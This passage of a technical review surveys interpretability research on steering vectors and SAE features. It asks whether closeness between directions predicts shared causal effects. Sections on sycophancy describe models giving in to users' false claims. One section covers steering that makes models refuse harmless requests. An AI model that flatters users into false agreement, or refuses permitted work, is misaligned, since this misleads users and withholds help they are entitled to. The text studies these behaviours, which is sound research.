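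Among matches that became active in the retrained SAEs, cosine and specificity correlated at 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. Cosine may therefore be least reliable in the SAEs that most need checking. But these figures come from 21 features in the good SAE and 18 in the poor one, with one training run per SAE. The poor SAE also changed a lot between runs, and 18 of the 22 features passed the cosine test after it was retrained.

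Bal also tried the method on an SAE for GPT-2-small, building a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts matched an SAE feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features was never active on its concept's prompts. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines with them were both positive and negative, with absolute values from 0.30 to 0.70. Bal leaves open whether this feature serves several concepts or the concept directions share something unrelated to their meaning. Either way, sharing a nearest SAE feature is weak evidence that two concepts are related.

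### Crowded neighbourhoods and side effects

A feature with many close neighbours might disturb more of them when researchers steer with it. Duan tested whether such crowding predicts side effects, using 300 features in each of four models. Decoder crowding is

crowding of f = average of |cos(d_f, d_g)| over the K features g closest to f

To measure side effects, Duan added each feature's decoder direction to the activation at the last token of a text, then counted how many features in a fixed panel changed by more than 0.05. The panel consisted of frequently active features from a later layer's SAE.

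Duan also computed other properties before steering, such as the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, co-activation, and the direct effect of the decoder direction on the logits. Duan then fitted a regression to some of the features and used it to predict the steering results for the rest. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values. Consistency is how closely a feature's logit changes agree across texts. The predictions in the last column use every property except the strength of the feature's activations.

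| Model | Consistency, from crowding | Side effects, from crowding | Side effects, from all encoder and decoder geometry | Side effects, from nearly all properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | not reported | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor of side effects, and steering with more crowded features moved more of the panel. In Pythia-70M, more crowded features had less consistent effects, but crowding did not predict how much of the panel moved. In Gemma-2-2B, crowding predicted side effects less well than activation strength did (0.17 versus 0.29).

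The result for Llama-3.1-8B provides little evidence about neighbours. Decoder directions in its SAE differ in length, so adding a longer one is a stronger intervention. Decoder length alone correlated at 0.41 with the number of panel features that moved and at 0.73 with the size of the change in the logits. The 0.54 in the table may therefore mostly reflect the strength of the intervention.

Duan next used the predictions to choose features that should steer cleanly and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2-small, features chosen by geometry moved 12.1 panel features on average, compared with 15.1 for features predicted to be messy. The advantage remained after dividing by the size of the logit change, but it disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength.

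A second SAE for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B tests how far the method carries over. In the SAE with 32,000 features, features predicted from geometry to be clean had fewer side effects for their size than those predicted to be messy (0.22 against 0.27), but in the SAE with 128,000 features they had slightly more (0.27 against 0.25). Neither difference is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of tests, so there is no good evidence that geometry alone can identify clean features in this model.

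Even the GPT-2 result does not establish that steering a feature mainly affects its neighbours, because the count ignores which panel features changed. A feature that strongly activated only its five closest neighbours would score 5, less than one that slightly changed 20 unrelated features. Researchers could run a better test with the data from Duan's runs by comparing the change in each panel feature with the cosine between its decoder direction and the steered feature's, and with the dot product of its encoder vector and the steered feature's decoder direction.

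### Wider dictionaries

Wider SAEs have more features in the same number of dimensions, and some of these may be fragments of a single feature in a smaller SAE. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. From the narrowest SAE to the widest, the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6, while the number they classed as causally active grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427.

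One explanation is that wide SAEs contain many features that barely affect the output, and another is that their features are active less often. Sarkar and Deka scored each feature by its estimated effect averaged over 200 texts. They kept the number of features active at once about the same across widths, so with 64 times as many features, the average feature is active about a sixty-fourth as often. A feature that has a large effect but is rarely active can therefore fall below the threshold.

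They used these counts to estimate the effective rank of M̄ = E[JᵀJ], a measure of how many directions the later layers respond to. It is highest when the layers respond equally in all directions, in which case ordinary cosine is exact for small pushes. The estimate was 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, which would support using cosine. But the 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the maximum, and another measure based on the same scores gave only about 280. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to count against *FishBack*'s finding that responses are highly unequal.

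The number of causally active features also dipped at a width of 65,536 before rising again. Sarkar and Deka suggest that one direction had split into two features, each with too small a share of the effect to reach the threshold. If so, the two features should have close decoder directions and similar effects on the output. Sarkar and Deka had not saved the decoder directions, so they looked for features with similar effect scores instead. They say a proper test would need a new run.

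## Close pairs that act differently and distant pairs that act alike

The closeness of two directions cannot perfectly predict whether they have similar effects. Orthogonal directions can in principle have identical effects, and in real models, intervening on one can change the other in later layers. Several studies report larger exceptions, in which two related concepts have separate causal effects or very different directions have the same effect. A convincing case of separation needs two directions that are close at the layer where researchers intervene, and scores that have enough room to change if intervening on one concept affects the other. Most reported cases of separation lack one or the other.

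### Agreeing with true and false claims

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophantic and genuine agreement use the same direction. They used sums and simple factual questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. In each prompt, a user proposes an answer, which is correct in about half the prompts. They counted agreement with a correct answer as genuine and agreement with an incorrect one as sycophantic. They also studied praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant".

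In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both of them in every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the model at each layer with difference-in-means vectors. The table gives the average change across layers in percentage points, first for the target behaviour and then for whichever other behaviour changed most.

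| Steering | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Away from genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Towards praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The interventions were selective, but steering began to change behaviour only around layer 20, where the two agreement directions had already diverged. In the layers where their cosine was 0.99, steering had too little effect to show whether they act differently.

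The scores also left little room for cross-effects, because without steering the model already agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. Suppose it had only one direction, for agreement in general. Pushing towards it would make the model accept incorrect claims but could barely raise agreement with correct ones, which was already near its maximum. Pushing away from it would make the model reject correct claims but could barely lower agreement with incorrect ones, which was already near zero. Both interventions would look selective, so the two agreement rows of the table fit one direction as well as two.

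A harder test, on questions about common misconceptions, avoids much of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%. Steering at layer 46 along the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. If a single direction controlled both kinds of agreement, steering would probably have changed agreement with false claims more, because that rate could change much more. The sycophantic direction had a selectivity of 4.5 in the same test.

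In longer conversations, whether the two vectors had different effects depended on the measure. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two vectors had similar effects on how many times the model reversed its position, raising the number by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

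The largest cross-effect in the table comes from a distant pair. Steering Llama towards praise changed one of the agreement rates by 7.9 points on average, although praise was nearly orthogonal to both kinds of agreement. This steering also had by far the largest effect on its target, so some of the change may be general disruption.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy whose representations are close in one model and distant in another. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's view. The objections came from the same ten phrases in both cases.

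In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the two steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both behaviours about equally. The rates ranged from 63% to 82% as the steering strength varied. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked better on its own behaviour.

| Behaviour measured in Llama | Range with its own vector | Range with the other vector |
|---|---|---|
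| Factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
| Opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

The close pair shared its effects and the distant pair shared them less, as closeness would predict. But this compares only two models, which differ in many other ways. The distant pair also shared more than its overlap explains. If the two vectors are equally long, pushing along the factual one moves the activations slightly backwards along the opinion one. That would change opinion sycophancy by about 0.11 × 59, or 6 points, but Baez and colleagues measured a change of 19. The remaining effect must come from something else in the factual vector that later layers use.

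Giving each vector its own strength reduced sycophancy in Llama further. The lowest rates were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector. Some gain was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths allow many more settings than one.

### Judging harm and refusing

Two directions can appear equivalent on one measure and different on another. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the last token of the request. They built another from the difference between activations for refused and accepted requests, taken at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the chat format's closing markers.

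The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but steering along either one made models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. When they steered harmless requests towards harmfulness, the model increasingly answered "Certainly", but when they steered them towards refusal, it generally kept answering "No". The results were similar with other wordings and models.

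One explanation is that later layers use the model's judgement of harm to determine whether it refuses, so steering the judgement changes the refusal but not the reverse. Another is that the refusal direction mainly promotes words found in refusals, including "No". Zhao and colleagues favour a combination of the two. Without steering, the model already answered "No" to a harmless request, so the refusal direction had little room to show an effect in this part of the test.

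The cosine of 0.1 is also hard to interpret because the two directions come from different tokens. Building the harmfulness direction at both tokens and comparing the results would show how much of the distance comes from position. Zhao and colleagues call the cosine low because refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction and accepted requests averaged −0.14, but those figures compare single activations with a direction rather than two directions with each other.

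### Truth directions that read alike

Research on truth shows that closeness can predict what probes detect without predicting the effects of steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

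Ordinary cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations in the test data raised this to 98%.

The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' readings on the test data. A probe trained on the same kind of data almost always separated true from false, so any other probe whose readings closely agree with it must do well too.

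Similar readings do not imply similar effects. Readings depend on Σ, which describes how activations vary, while the effects of small pushes depend on M̄, which describes how later layers respond. Take two orthogonal directions of length 1,

a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2

and suppose activations vary mostly along the first entry, with variances of 100 and 1. The readings then have a correlation of 99/101, or 0.98. If later layers shrink the first entry to a tenth and keep the second, the effects have a cosine of −0.98. The two directions are excellent substitutes as probes and almost exact opposites for steering.

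Ying and colleagues tested steering in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a general probe on all their datasets together, removed from the activations what general probes could detect, and then trained separate probes on individual domains. This gave one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones. They added each direction while the model answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured

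log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same type)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Removing the general component made the specific directions orthogonal to it, so these pairs were not close by ordinary cosine. But a general and a specific direction can both separate true from false in the same domain, so their readings there must largely agree.

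The effects are small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.05, and a fall of 0.07 multiplies them by 0.93. The researchers used the same strength, −2, for every direction. Reversing the sign of a small push reverses its effect, so the general direction appears to affect the answers about as much as the specific ones, but with the opposite sign.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which fits the finding that the sycophancy direction harmed the answers even more. The test also used only factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets. They also suggest that general directions may be mixtures of domain-specific ones, and that only the components affect behaviour. But a simple mixture of directions that mostly help should itself help slightly, so this explanation works only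 if the harmful components make up a large share of the mixture or have a strong effect.

Closeness between truth directions also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama models, where 0.5 is chance. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller. Ying and colleagues propose that the greater separation between truth directions in chat models may explain why these models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this by changing how far apart the directions are.

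The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but by the middle layers they ranked them correctly. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and one that does not reverse explained about 10%. By layer 12, each explained about 33%. A study that measured closeness at an early layer and steered at a later one could therefore find an apparent exception that is due only to the change of layer. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the probes' geometry.

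### One task in several formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* gives a clearer case of close vectors with different effects. It built function vectors, like those Nadaf studied, by adding the outputs of the attention heads that most helped a model perform a task. The seven tasks included giving opposites, giving synonyms and translating. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from prompts with the same question format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered all seven tasks. Yet when the test used the same format as those prompts, each vector raised the probability of answers suited to its own task.

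As with the emotion vectors, the high cosine depends on the baseline. If seven equally long vectors all had cosines of 0.90 with one another, subtracting their average would leave cosines of −0.17. The original vectors are close because they share a large component, and their effects differ because of the small part they don't share. The vectors that the researchers added are a real exception, but they might not be one after a baseline is subtracted.

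Vectors for the same task but different types of question were nearly orthogonal, and their effects differed too. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". A vector for opposites from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from open-ended French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

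The paper also reports on vectors built from attention heads whose outputs group by task regardless of format. These vectors were more alike across formats than function vectors were, and so were their effects. In the same test, all three versions raised "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. Across tasks and models, these vectors also produced more similar next-word probabilities than function vectors did, but they usually had smaller effects on the right answer. The comparison between formats therefore supports a link between closeness and effect, although the comparison between tasks is evidence against it.

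A 2024 forum post made a stronger claim about distant directions. It reported more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that each made a language model write code. One reply was that every vector may partly overlap with a single true direction for code. Any such overlap would have to be small on average, because the squared cosines between a fixed direction and a set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors overlap equally with the true direction, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, with it.

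A push along one of these vectors would then move the activations along the true direction by only 3.5% of the push's length. That might be enough if the push is large or later layers are very sensitive to the true direction. But in a space with 2,048 dimensions, a push along a random vector would typically move them by 2.2%, nearly two thirds as much. If this overlap explained the whole effect, many random vectors of the same length should also noticeably affect code writing. If they don't, it is more likely that the model has several routes to the same behaviour.

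Even unrelated words can share effects. In 2025, Zur and colleagues described token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of an unrelated number. The last layer of a language model offers a simple way for this to happen. Adding cγ(x) to the final vector, where γ(x) is the vector for word x, changes the logit of another word y by

c γ(x)·γ(y)

A vocabulary has many more words than the word vectors have dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Some unrelated words must have overlapping vectors, and pushing the model's activations towards one word's vector then raises the other word's logit. The closeness of the two vectors would predict this effect better than human judgements of how similar the words are in meaning.

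### Readable but inert

Some directions seem to represent a concept without affecting it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent six aspects of their situation, including perceived risk and the audience's expertise. For each aspect, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different introductions. For audience expertise, one introduction asked for an explanation for a PhD researcher and the other for a five-year-old.

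Probes distinguished the two audiences with 0.99 accuracy in Qwen3-30B and 1.00 in Qwen3-235B. But steering along the probes' directions changed a score for adapting to the audience by less than 0.05. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode the audience but don't use it when they generate text.

Information about the audience did reach the output, though perhaps not along the probe's direction. The models adapted to the audience when the prompt named it, and answers for researchers were 1.85 times as long on average. The introductions also used different words, which a probe can detect without detecting a representation of the audience itself. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for computational effort was already perfect at the first layer.

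The steering test may also have been too weak. Li and colleagues used steering vectors of length 1 in every model, without scaling them to the size of the activations, and tested them on school maths problems, which leave little room for changes in technical language. When they added all six directions at once on 16 general-knowledge questions, the audience score in Qwen3-235B rose by 0.85. Either the audience direction works under those conditions, or the other five directions affected the score despite being nearly orthogonal to the audience direction.

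In the same study, the six aspects were distant when represented by probe directions but close when represented by differences in mean activations. The probe directions were nearly orthogonal, with a largest absolute cosine of 0.25 and an average below 0.06. The differences in mean activations lay mostly along one line, which accounted for 68% to 97% of their variation and which Li and colleagues interpret as a signal that someone has modified the prompt. Li and colleagues steered only with the probe directions, so it remains unknown whether the closer vectors would have shared more effects.

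### Three conditions for an effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an account of when a direction affects a concept. They measure the concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let r be a vector with 1 for each of those tokens and 0 for the rest, and let J be the Jacobian for the current context. To first order, adding v to the activations changes the concept's probability by

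σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the choice between tokens overall. The second, responsiveness, is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. The third, alignment, is how strongly the push favours the concept's tokens over others. For a cross-effect, v is the direction for concept A and r marks the tokens for concept B. The cosine between the two concept directions is not in the formula, so it can predict the cross-effect only through its connection with capacity and alignment.

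Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In a typical context, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Sarkar and Deka's estimate was much higher, at about 2,000, but it was very uncertain and was based on an average over many texts. The sensitive directions differ between contexts, so an average can cover many more dimensions than any one context does.

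Two directions can be close overall and still differ within such a small sensitive region, which in Gemma-2-9B had about 25 of 3,584 dimensions. A random direction of length 1 has a component about 0.08 long within any 25 dimensions. Two directions with a cosine of 0.90 differ by a vector of length 0.45, which is more than enough for those components to point in opposite directions. Difference-in-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random ones, but components twice as long could still be opposite.

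Low capacity also helps explain why some readable directions are inert. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 most sensitive directions. These probes steered better than ordinary ones, with median improvements ranging from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Shafran and Geva chose the best steering strength for each setting separately, so stronger steering alone does not explain the improvement. The restricted probes often steered about as well as difference-in-means vectors. Li and colleagues' audience direction would be a natural candidate for the same restriction.

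Responsiveness depends on the context and the concept, not on the direction. It equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of the concept's tokens. This is 0.5 when p is 50%, about 0.1 when p is 1% or 99%, and 0.01 when p is 0.01%. The same push can therefore affect two close concepts very differently if the context makes words for only one of them likely. As long as the text remained reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Steering with random vectors had a similar effect, so this limit comes mainly from the context.

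Alignment can vary even within one prompt. In one example, the prompt describes box A as blue and box B as green, then asks for the colour of box A. Shafran and Geva added a vector for green at different tokens and calculated its effect on the answer. The final token had the highest capacity, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green". Adding the vector at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final token.

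They also calculated the best-aligned direction for each concept in different contexts. In early layers, the same concept's directions in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers they were more similar, but in most models their cosines stayed below 0.2. When the researchers applied a direction from one context to another, it achieved less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

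The low cosines may overstate how much the useful directions vary. The calculation maximises alignment, with a penalty on long vectors, but does not account for capacity, so it can give a lot of weight to components that barely affect the output. A birth-year probe with no penalty did much the same in Emneby and colleagues' study. The transfer results are stronger evidence because they compare effects on the output instead of angles between vectors.

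*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* defines the ideal steering direction for each prompt as the one that leads from the prompt's current activation to a fluent output that expresses the concept. A real steering vector also has a component at right angles to this direction, which can help or hinder steering depending on the other concepts it contains. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.90 with the ideal direction can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other. Under the paper's assumptions, researchers can estimate the size of the right-angled component from the activations, but they cannot determine whether it will help.

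Shafran and Geva tested how the three factors combine by steering with difference-in-means vectors on 16,000 web passages and comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, the vector could suppress its own concept. Much of this pattern was likely because the formula multiplies the factors, and a product is small when one of its factors is small. The experiment also showed that ordinary text varies enough to produce all eight combinations of high and low factors, and that the pattern holds for actual interventions as well as first-order estimates.

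The same variation can hide a cross-effect when researchers average over passages, because steering towards sadness might raise anger in one passage and lower it in another. Recording capacity, responsiveness and alignment for each passage would distinguish such concepts from a pair that never interacts.
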